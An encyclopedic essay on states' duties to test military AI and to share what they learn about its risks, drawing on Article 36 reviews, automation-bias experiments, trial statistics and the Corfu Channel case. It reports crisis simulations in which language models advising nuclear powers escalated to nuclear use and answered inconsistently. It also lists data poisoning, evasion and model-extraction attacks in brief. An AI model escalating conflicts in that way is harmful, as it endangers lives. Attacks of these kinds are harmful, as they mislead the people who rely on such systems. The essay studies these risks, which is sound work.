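# The duty of states to build and share technical knowledge about the risks of military AI

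## Military AI and the kinds of knowledge that reduce its risks

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces. It includes weapons that pick their own targets, as well as software that sorts drone footage, plans supply convoys, predicts engine failures or screens job applications. Armed forces are adopting these systems faster than most governments can judge how they go wrong, and the militaries that can judge this keep much of what they know secret. This has raised the legal and ethical question of whether a state that understands how military AI fails has a duty to find out more about the failures, and a separate duty to tell others. Much depends on the kind of knowledge involved. A warning that a system works poorly in bad weather and the source code of a targeting system are both technical knowledge, but few people would want a state to treat them alike.

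### What military AI covers

In 2023 the Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). Its *Responsible by Design* (2025) uses the OECD's definition of AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input what predictions, recommendations or decisions to produce. Most of the current problems come from machine learning, a branch of AI in which the program derives its rules from patterns in a large set of examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by engineers.

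*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (2025), sorts the uses of military AI into command and control, intelligence, autonomy, logistics, training and office work. It adds that states also disagree about what "military" means. Some armed forces guard borders, fight organized crime or deliver disaster relief, so the same surveillance program may count as military in one country and civilian in another.

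Decision-support systems analyse data and recommend actions, such as possible targets, to a human who decides. A prominent example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies to the US military. It combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one platform and speeds up target selection. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, after the United States had gone to war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that the platform now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting.

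Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Russia's Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. It reportedly has AI-based targeting, and Russian forces have used it widely in Ukraine. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the weapons already in service, along with Ukraine's Saker Scout quadcopter. The paper also notes that a loitering munition may switch between human-authorized and automatic modes from one mission to the next, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether a particular attack was autonomous.

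*The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025) points out that neither "military AI" nor "autonomous weapons" is a category that contains the other, although people often use the terms as synonyms. Maven, for example, is military AI but does not fire weapons. Israel's Harpy, a munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals, is an autonomous weapon, but its simple tracking functions use no modern machine learning.

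Much less is publicly known about AI in nuclear command. The concern extends to the whole network of sensors, communication links and people through which a leader learns of an attack and orders a response. AI could enter that network well before the launch decision, for instance in software that sifts sensor data for signs of incoming missiles. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that secrecy makes any detailed account of such uses partly speculative. Several nuclear-armed states have declared that they have no plans to bring AI into nuclear decision-making. GC REAIM wants states to go further and make a legally binding agreement that humans keep the decision to authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Such a commitment would still leave open what software prepares the information on which the leader decides.

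### How military AI does harm

Machine learning relies on correlations, and a correlation that holds in one place may not hold in another. For example, a system trained to find tanks in desert photographs may have learned to find dust trails and hard shadows instead. Engineers would not discover this from desert trials, where the system would score well, but it could fail in snow, where there is no dust. For this reason, Persi Paoli and colleagues say that nobody can assume a system that passed its checks for the desert will do equally well in a snowy environment. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this problem brittleness, as engineers do, and describe a less obvious form of it. Developers may train a system on data from many climates but tune and test it only in temperate Europe. Each round of tuning then fits the system more closely to Europe, so it can fail in the tropics even though its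 training data included them.

Such failures are hard to notice because the program returns an answer whether or not it is correct. They can result from unfamiliar customs as well as unfamiliar terrain. For example, software that flags armed men as threats will raise false alarms in a region where carrying a rifle is customary.

An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. In an evasion attack, the enemy alters what the sensors see, perhaps with paint or decoys, so that the system assigns the wrong label. In data poisoning, someone slips false examples into the training data, so the system learns errors before it is deployed. A sponge attack overloads a system with inputs that look legitimate until it can no longer keep up. Deception like this makes an average test score a poor guide for a commander trying to predict how a system will perform in the next battle. A recognizer might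 miss only two vehicles in a hundred on average but nearly every vehicle with a certain pattern on its roof, and an intelligent opponent will look for that pattern.

Some harm occurs even when the software works as its designers intended. Operators may accept a recommendation without checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, and speed makes this worse. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. That is about one every 86 seconds, though the figure does not show how long anyone spent on a target, because planners may prepare target lists in advance and many people work in parallel. Still, former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely performed as programmed and that the humans behind them may be unable to keep up.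 *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that a human's approval may not amount to control if AI has already narrowed the choice and the time for making it.

One strike from that first day shows how hard it is to determine what role trust played. Missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also described an internal Pentagon review that the department has not released. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, lists outdated satellite imagery and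 staff cuts among the review's findings, as well as overreliance on AI. AI's part in those findings is therefore smaller than the headline suggests. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but the software could still have contributed, because automation bias affects the people who make such decisions. While the review remains unpublished, outsiders cannot tell how much the recommendation influenced the decision.

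Operators may also trust a system too little and ignore it when its output is correct, so a vague or exaggerated warning can cause harm.

Escalation between states is the harm with the least direct evidence, and writers on the subject reason mostly from scenarios. In the best-known one, a "flash war", two automated systems react to each other so fast that a crisis grows before either government can step in. In a slower version, from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, an armed system on a disputed border mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or advises soldiers to do so. Fear of falling behind may also push states to field systems before they have finished testing them. Escalation complicates sharing because, unlike the other harms, it arises from how two sides' systems interact, so a state cannot measure it by testing only its own equipment.

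### Who bears the harm and who holds the knowledge

In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, three farm workers were driving through the Syrian village of Barisha, about 300 metres away. Maven's image recognition detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two of the men and severed the third man's right arm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

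The software detected a vehicle that was there, and nothing in this account suggests that it malfunctioned. If the men were what they said they were, the error lay in judging the vehicle to be a threat. Knowledge about how that judgment is made concerns people and procedures as much as code.

The case also shows why the deploying state's own citizens may never feel the harm. Armed forces often use these systems abroad, and a person whom a system misidentifies in Syria has no vote in the United States, no right to question its officials and usually no idea that software was involved. Developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, where American forces introduced the system in December 2017. Shabibi finds that civilian harm there rose when the software was introduced and sees no evidence that it made strikes safer. The timing does not prove that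 the software caused the rise. Testing the link would require knowing which strikes Maven aided, and even the number of those strikes is classified.

Cost explains part of this concentration of knowledge. Building a capable model takes skilled people, good data and a lot of computing power, and export controls limit who can buy the most advanced chips. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study-group paper by Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), argues that smaller states therefore tend to license models from private companies. A licence gives them the product, but not necessarily the training data or the record of failed trials.

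Even the large military powers depend on a few firms for expertise, so the company knows how it built the model while the military knows what happened in the field. Outside researchers, who might combine this knowledge, have had little part in military governance, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain, and many militaries worry that they lack AI experts of their own. Militaries also learn about failures by using the systems, so a force with 100,000 users will keep learning things that a force with none cannot.

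### Risk knowledge and capability knowledge

Risk knowledge is knowledge of how a system fails, how often, under what conditions, and what prevents or limits the harm. Capability knowledge makes a system more effective at its military task. For example, the finding that a recognition system confuses ambulances with troop carriers at dusk is risk knowledge, while a design that doubles the range at which it spots troop carriers is capability knowledge. A duty to share would be fairly easy to state if all knowledge fit neatly into one of these categories, because states could be required to share risk knowledge and allowed to keep the rest.

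Knowledge can also be either codified or tacit. Codified knowledge is recorded in documents, data or code, so one state can send it to another. Tacit knowledge, a term from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is know-how that documents do not capture and that people pick up by working together. An experienced tester has a feel for which odd cases will break a recognition system. An operator learns that a certain kind of alert near a certain kind of road is usually a tractor. Harper quotes Stanley as saying that the Pentagon's developers push out algorithms and that the operational community then takes the process and reconstructs it. Much of what those users learn in doing so probably never gets into a manual.

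Tacit knowledge is hard to share through documents. A ministry that has never run a trial may follow every step of a 200-page test protocol and still choose the wrong cases. Tacit knowledge is also harder to leak, since an enemy who steals the protocol faces the same difficulty. To pass on this knowledge, states must lend or train people, which costs more than sending a file and requires more trust.

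### A ladder of detail

States can share the same piece of knowledge at very different levels of detail. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical image recognizer ("X") that performs badly in snow.

| Level | What the sender passes on | What a friendly military gains | What an enemy gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| General concept | Recognizers trained without snow scenes often fail in snow | A reason to run trials before a winter deployment | Little that engineers do not already know |
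| Method | How to set up a snow trial: vehicles, angles, light, scoring | The means to test its own systems | The same means, for its own systems |
| Test result | X misses four vehicles in ten in snow | Grounds for limiting X, if it uses X | A good time to move its vehicles |
| Raw data | The trial images, with X's answer to each | A chance to recheck the result and find other faults | The angles and paint schemes that X misses, and material to train a recognizer |
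| Working system | X itself | Independent testing, without relying on anyone's word | Unlimited practice at deceiving X, and perhaps a copy |

The levels run from general to specific, but more specific knowledge is not always more dangerous to share. A method may help a rival more than a test result would if the rival has poor testing and no prospect of facing X. At the last level, a state that exports a working system may also reveal more than it intends, including some of its data. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe attacks in which someone with access to a model duplicates it by querying it (model extraction), recovers private data from it (model inversion) or establishes whether a given image was among its training examples (membership inference).

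### Three cases

A general warning that a certain class of image recognizer fails in snow is mostly risk knowledge. A military that receives it can hold a system back until after winter trials, or keep a second human check in place. An enemy learns that snow may be a good time to move, but not which systems have the fault or how severe it is, and an army that fights in winter would probably try moving in snow anyway. A developer could respond to the warning by collecting images taken in snow and building a better weapon, but the warning adds only a little capability because the developer still has to do all of that work.

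A measured failure rate for a fielded system can help an enemy as well as an ally. Suppose that a vehicle-recognition system, X, misses one vehicle in ten in the desert and four in ten in snow. For an ally that has bought X, this is the most useful kind of risk knowledge, because the ally can now decide when to use X and when to leave it switched off. An enemy can use the same figures to decide when to move its vehicles. The rate fits the definition of risk knowledge because it describes a failure, but it also exposes a weakness. A state that uses a different recognizer gains little from it, because performance does not carry over from one system or setting to another. A precise rate is therefore worth sharing only with those who use or may soon use the same system. It becomes less sensitive once the developer has retrained X and the old rate no longer holds.

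The test method is the hardest to classify. For example, a test might find the conditions under which a recognizer confuses civilian with military vehicles. Its user would learn where not to trust the system, but could also collect more pictures of those conditions and retrain the recognizer. The same correction would then lead to fewer strikes on buses and more on troop carriers.

Something like this may have happened after Minab. US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Better verification should keep schools off a target list and also identify military targets more accurately. Whether a method counts as risk or capability knowledge therefore depends on who receives it and what they do with it. Nuclear states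 have faced the same difficulty with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.

The distinction still seems useful, even though few pieces of knowledge are purely of one kind. A state can ask how much a disclosure would reduce accidents and how much it would add to the recipient's fighting power, and the answers are very different for the snow warning and the blueprint of a seeker head. But the cases do rule out a blanket duty to share all risk knowledge. Such a duty would cover the failure rate, which an enemy could exploit, yet it might not cover the test method, because a state could object that the method improves targeting.

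### Governments and societies as recipients

A state can share knowledge with other governments, through diplomats, military staffs or technical agencies, and ask them to keep it confidential. It can also share knowledge with parliaments, researchers and the public, at home or abroad. States might owe a duty to either audience, and a state could fulfil one duty completely while ignoring the other.

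Governments need knowledge they can act on. An ally that flies the same drones wants the failure rate and perhaps the raw data, and it can store both on a classified network. A parliament wants to know whether ministers have told it the truth about how much control humans retain, and it may need to see a test result in closed session to find out. Researchers most need methods and data, because they can check them and find what the military missed. A general account is often enough for the public until something goes wrong. After a strike like the one in Minab, people want to know what the software recommended and who checked it.

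Open consultations reach fewer people than their designers hope. The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI led to a call for views from states, scientists and industry. Afina and Persi Paoli report that parts of the technical community do not know about such calls, and that those who do, especially organizations from the Global South, often lack the staff to respond.

A confidential exchange between friendly governments would not always reach the people with the strongest claim to an explanation. The survivor in Barisha had no government that Washington would have briefed. The families in Minab live under a government that was at war with the United States, and Iran's armed forces will also read whatever the Pentagon publishes for the families.

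## The duty to find out how military AI fails

Before a state can share knowledge about the risks of military AI, someone has to produce it. This takes trials, skilled staff and people willing to record bad results, so a ministry in a hurry will be tempted to skip the work. The moral objection is that a state that fields a system capable of killing the wrong people puts those people at risk, and it is usually the only party able to measure that risk. An engineer who opens a bridge without testing it cannot excuse a collapse by saying that he never knew how much it could carry. Military secrecy, the usual argument against sharing, does not justify skipping the tests, because testing reveals nothing to an enemy as long as the results stay secret.

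### What a weapons review requires

The most specific legal basis is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The words "in some" matter for AI because a system may be lawful in one setting but not in another. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer could approve the vehicle and restrict it to the conditions in which it works, but only if someone has also tested it in the harder conditions.

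Article 36 creates a need for technical knowledge, because a lawyer cannot judge whether a weapon can distinguish civilians from soldiers without evidence of how it performs. The article does not mention trials, however, and Buchan reads it as requiring a legal assessment, not a study of the weapon's efficiency. He puts the burden on the technical experts, who have to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to limit it to defensive tasks or stable surroundings, insist on direct human control, or reject it. Buchan adds that a good test record without a technical explanation may owe more to luck than to judgement. His demand for an explanation seems too strict. Doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because large trials show that they work, and a large and varied trial of a recognition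 system provides the same kind of evidence.

The obligation does not cover all military AI. A "means" of warfare is usually defined as equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability. Buchan includes Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which mark suspected militants and buildings as possible targets, even though humans make the final decision. He excludes software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review a platform like Maven unless the Pentagon's lawyers treat the platform as part of a weapon.

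More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, India and Turkey are not. The first two review new weapons anyway, though the United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it. Others argue that the duty to review weapons binds every state. CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, bases the duty on the ban on using unlawful weapons, which a state can hardly obey without checking its weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) relies on the duty in the Geneva Conventions to "ensure respect" for the law of war. Buchan accepts the ICRC's argument only in part, because he thinks that duty requires a review only before a weapon enters service and only against the law of war, whereas Article 36 applies from the first study and covers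 all the international law that binds the state.

Compliance is poor even among the parties. A 2019 article that Buchan cites counted fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews. The true number could be higher, because the count is old and a state may hold reviews without announcing them, but it would have to be many times higher for most parties to be meeting their obligation.

Article 36 also does not oblige a state to publish what it finds. According to the commentary quoted in the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, parties must set up internal procedures, and other parties can ask to be informed about them, but this does not give them a right to the results. The documents states have published explain how they review weapons, but not whether a particular drone passed. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) collects questionnaire answers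 from the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and six countries in continental Europe. The answers describe who conducts the review, how each state reads its obligations and what methods it uses. Australia issued a guide to its own process in 2024, and France has proposed that states exchange information on their procedures and agree on best practices.

### Precaution in attack and the right to life

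A weapons review takes place before a system is used, while the duty of precaution applies to every attack. Article 57 of the same Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and to minimize harm to civilians. Most lawyers regard the core of this rule as customary law, which also binds states outside the Protocol. Buchan notes that the commander on the spot is often the best judge of what is feasible, but a commander cannot allow for a fault that nobody has measured. If a recognition system confuses ambulances with troop carriers at dusk, the sensible precaution is to wait for daylight or send a second observer, and the commander will think of it only if testers have found and reported the confusion.

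Basing a duty to test on this rule is difficult because "feasible" refers to what people can do in the circumstances of the attack, with the information they have. A state that never tested its system could then claim that its commanders did all they could. This would reward ignorance, which the drafters probably did not intend. But it is unsettled whether the rule covers decisions that officials made years earlier, when they bought the system. Precaution gives a strong reason to test, but Article 36 is the firmer basis for a duty to do so in peacetime.

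Human rights law goes further in some respects. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, set out its reading of the right to life in General Comment 36. In the Committee's view, states must always consider the effect on the right to life when they deploy, use, sell or buy existing weapons, or develop and acquire new ones. The Committee also wrote that states should not develop and put into operation autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement "unless it has been established that their use conforms" with the right to life and other international law. This places the burden of proof on the state, which cannot simply point out that nobody has shown its weapon to be dangerous.

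The General Comment is broader than Article 36 because it covers the sale of weapons already in service. It also protects people abroad whose lives a state's military activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner, which would plausibly include the farm workers in Barisha, and it requires states to investigate suspected violations in armed conflict. Its legal force is weaker because a general comment is an influential interpretation, not a treaty. The United States, a party to the Covenant, has also long denied that the Covenant applies outside US territory.

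### Testing before deployment

Testers begin by defining the intended use. They specify which targets the system should recognize, in what terrain and weather, how long the operator has to decide, and what counts as a failure. An error rate means little without these details. The main danger is that soldiers will later use the system for something else. Maven was first used on drone footage from Somalia and now supports budgeting as well as the selection of targets in a major war. Legal reviews don't address this danger either, because they consider the normal or expected use of a weapon and leave out possible misuse.

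The next task is to test the system in surroundings and on equipment that represent this use. *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of tests for language models in military decisions, ran some models on a gaming-grade laptop to imitate the limited computing power available in the field, though by its own account the laptop cannot perfectly mirror classified military hardware. Good testers will vary the season, the light and the camera angle, but they are less likely to think of everything that war changes, such as smoke, wrecked roads and columns of refugees in borrowed army trucks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list gaps between performance in exercises and in combat among the risks of poorly validated systems.

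Ordinary trials also leave out the enemy, so a military needs a red team, a group that plays the adversary and tries to fool the system. Some attacks may try to make the system target civilians. In an example that Buchan cites, someone alters a school bus's appearance so that the system mistakes it for a military transport. A red team can prove that a weakness exists but not that none remains, because an opponent with two years and a captured drone may find one that the team missed in two weeks.

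### Testing the operator and the machine together

A recognizer with a known error rate may do more or less harm depending on who reads its output, so testers also need to measure how the person and the software perform together. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an early large experiment on this, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds they completed ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from what the experimenters described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after receiving it.

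People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. However, the figures count switches to both right and wrong answers, so they are not error rates. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points, which weakens the hope that test reports will prevent accidents.

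Soldiers may behave differently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's recommendation in 3.9% of cases, against 9.0% in the comparison group. These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they include rounds in which the advice was correct. For rounds with wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues estimated the rates at 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, while this made little difference to the comparison group.

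The study found no difference in how often cadets and the public rejected correct advice (44.4% and 45.1%). This result is hard to interpret because the number of rounds counted suggests that it includes people who already had the right answer and kept it. The comparison has other weaknesses. The two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets did better in the practice rounds. The difference the study did find persisted when the researchers controlled for practice scores, but nothing shows that military training caused it. Cadets doing a task on a screen for a little course credit are also in a very different situation from an officer who has approved targets for 14 hours. The experiment is still a useful model for militaries because it measures the kind of error that a test of the software alone would miss.

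### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into invented crises to study whether an AI adviser would make a war more likely, because no test range can show this. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced its own intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

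Each model crossed the scale's threshold for tactical nuclear use in 64% to 86% of its games. None chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, though in two of those cases the simulated accidents caused the last step. The most instructive result for testers is that GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. It would have seemed cautious if tested only without deadlines. Payne warns that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details.

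*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 151 scenarios, each ending in one multiple-choice question. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that also builds a language model for military use. They varied the country the model was advising, and each model answered every version five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers in total. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose use less than 2% of the time.

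The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some of the variation may be appropriate.

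The figures in the two studies depend heavily on study design. Nuclear use looks common in Payne's games and very rare in the benchmark, partly because Payne recorded the highest point of a long contest, while Jensen and colleagues recorded single answers. Neither figure estimates the chance that a real military staff with an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike, and neither study tested whether officers would follow the models' advice. The benchmark does not define correct answers or include human results for comparison. Its fixed options also shaped the outcome, since models that could reply "none of the above" did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers. A fielded system would have its own instructions, data and tools, and developers replace the underlying models within months.

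Simulations can nevertheless reveal specific weaknesses, such as advice that changes when someone repeats a question or mentions a deadline. But they cannot certify that a model is safe, and nobody has an instrument that can determine what a model will do in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with the inspection of Soviet missiles under a 1987 treaty, when neutron detectors could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical.

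### Monitoring, investigations and updates

Once a system is in service, its operators can record each recommendation, what they did about it and what happened next. These records may reveal drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from the training data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that models advising commanders may drift in ways that operators cannot detect, so someone has to compare the records with the original test results. The records are weakest on outcomes, because a unit knows which alerts it dismissed but may never learn what the system overlooked or who was in a vehicle the unit hit.

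Investigations fill part of this gap. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures, in which an automated aid made an error and established practice favoured the automatic settings. An inquiry that examined only the software would have missed the role of established practice. People can also reject correct information from a machine. In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. Investigators can learn about such failures only if someone reports the incident and the unit has kept a record of what the screen showed and which version of the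 software was running.

The version matters because an update can make earlier results obsolete. If a developer retrains a recognizer on pictures of snow, it may improve in winter but get worse in the desert, and the old desert trials would not reveal this. Buchan argues that the law requires a new review only after a material change, such as giving cyber-defence software the ability to attack an intruder's network. Making a drone lighter and more fuel-efficient would not require one. He rejects the view that states must review AI continuously, but Australia intends to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons over the whole life of the system.

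Buchan's test works well for changes that an engineer can describe in advance, but it is harder to apply to retraining, which may alter thousands of decisions without adding a new function. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks to the review of cyber weapons for guidance, since these also keep changing after a state acquires them. A practical solution would be to rerun a fixed set of trials after every update and consult lawyers if the results shift noticeably. The testers would have to keep some of the trials hidden from the developers, who might otherwise tune the system to pass them.

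### How many trials are enough

Suppose a military wants to show that a recognizer mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one less than once in 1,000 cases. It runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, because a higher rate would make the result even less likely. For small *p*, solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives approximately *p* = 3/*n*.

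A thousand clean trials therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A system that fails once in 500 cases, twice as often as the military allows, would still get through 1,000 trials without a failure about 13% of the time. To show that the system meets the target of 1 in 1,000, the military needs about 3,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,750 in total.

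If three states own the same recognizer and each has run 1,000 trials without a failure, none can demonstrate the target alone, but together they have 3,000 trials and can. This is a clear practical benefit of sharing, but it requires that the states ran the same version of the software, used the same definition of failure, and tested in the same conditions, or at least in a mixture that matches the intended use. If one tested in the desert, another in farmland and the third in snow, the pooled trials support a claim about the average of the three settings, but the bound for snow is still 3 in 1,000.

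States can easily overlook whether their trials are independent. A thousand frames from one drone flight show the same few vehicles repeatedly, so they provide far less evidence than a thousand independent trials. If three states all use the manufacturer's test images, they have repeated the same experiment. The calculation is also invalid if a state shares only the trials in which the system did not fail. Even if every state reports all its results, the pooled trials do not measure how the system would perform against an enemy who deliberately seeks out the rare case in which it fails.

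### States that cannot afford large trials

A small state may object that it has neither the money nor the engineers to run 3,000 trials. If the law required every state to run that many, only rich countries could lawfully use military AI, and the duty would protect their advantage.

The law is more flexible than the objection implies. Article 36 prescribes no method, and according to Buchan a state can appoint a temporary committee or even a single official, provided that the reviewer has the necessary legal expertise and understands the technology well enough. The duty of precaution requires only what is feasible. So the effort can reasonably vary with a state's means, but a lack of money should not lower the standard of evidence for a use that puts people at risk. A state that has run 100 trials without a failure can claim a failure rate below about 3%. That rate may be acceptable for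 a system that alerts a guard to movement at a depot, but far too high for one that picks out vehicles in a town. A state that can't afford to gather more evidence can restrict the system to tasks in which mistakes do little harm, or have a person check every decision.

A country under invasion is a harder case, because waiting for more trials also leads to deaths. The fair comparison is with the weapon its army would otherwise use. A drone that picks the wrong vehicle in 3% of attacks may still endanger fewer civilians than unguided artillery. Such a state could justify early use, but it would have a stronger obligation to record what happens and to stop if the results are bad.

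Most small states will buy their systems rather than build them. According to ICRC guidance quoted by Buchan, a buyer "cannot simply rely on the vendor or manufacturer's position" about legality, or on another state's evaluation. The United Kingdom conducts its own review even of equipment that a foreign military already uses. Buchan adds that a buyer may combine the weapon with other equipment or tactics that the seller never considered.

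A buyer can reject the seller's conclusion and still use the seller's data. If a manufacturer has 3,000 clean trials from central Europe, a buyer in the tropics can check whether they apply to its own version and conditions instead of repeating them all. A small trial can reveal a serious mismatch. If the system fails in one of every 20 cases in the tropics, 60 local trials have about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Most armed forces that can afford the system could probably run that many, especially with outside help in procurement. But the buyer needs the original data to make the comparison, and the company may refuse to share it.

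## Whether states are bound to share what they know

Other states, and the people endangered by a state's military AI, want to know what that state has learned from testing it. Its duty to tell them depends on whether they invoke binding law, a political commitment or encouragement. Binding law consists of treaties and custom, which is the general practice that states follow because they regard it as law. A state that breaks binding law owes reparation to the state it has injured. A political commitment is a public promise without legal force, so a government that abandons one may lose credibility but owes nobody compensation. Encouragement is weaker still, because the state has not promised to do what it is encouraged to do.

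The verb usually shows which of these a text is. Parties to a treaty "shall" do something or "undertake" to do it. Governments at a summit "commit" to doing something, or declare that states "should" do it. The UN General Assembly mostly "encourages" and "calls upon". But the verb's legal force also depends on the powers of whoever uses it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that in December 2025 the Assembly "demanded" human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters, so the demand did not bind even the states that voted for it.

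### The duty to warn in the Corfu Channel case

The best-known precedent for a duty to warn is the Corfu Channel case. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers, *Saumarez* and *Volage*, struck mines in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain sued Albania before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, and won in 1949. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but it concluded that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, because Albania kept a close watch on the strait. Albania therefore had a duty to tell shipping about the minefield and to warn the approaching warships.

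The 1907 convention on naval mines applied only in wartime, so the Court relied on three general principles: "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war", the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of others. None of these is specific to mines, so lawyers invoke the case for other dangers.

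Suppose that a coastal state guards a strait with armed sea drones, and its own trials show that they mistake fishing boats for raiders in fog. This closely resembles the facts of 1946. The danger is in the state's waters, the state knows about it, and foreign ships have a right to pass. It should not matter that the danger comes from a classifier's errors rather than from mines. The state would also have to disclose little. Albania had to reveal that there were mines and where they were, but not how they worked. The coastal state could likewise tell ships to keep away in fog without publishing an error rate.

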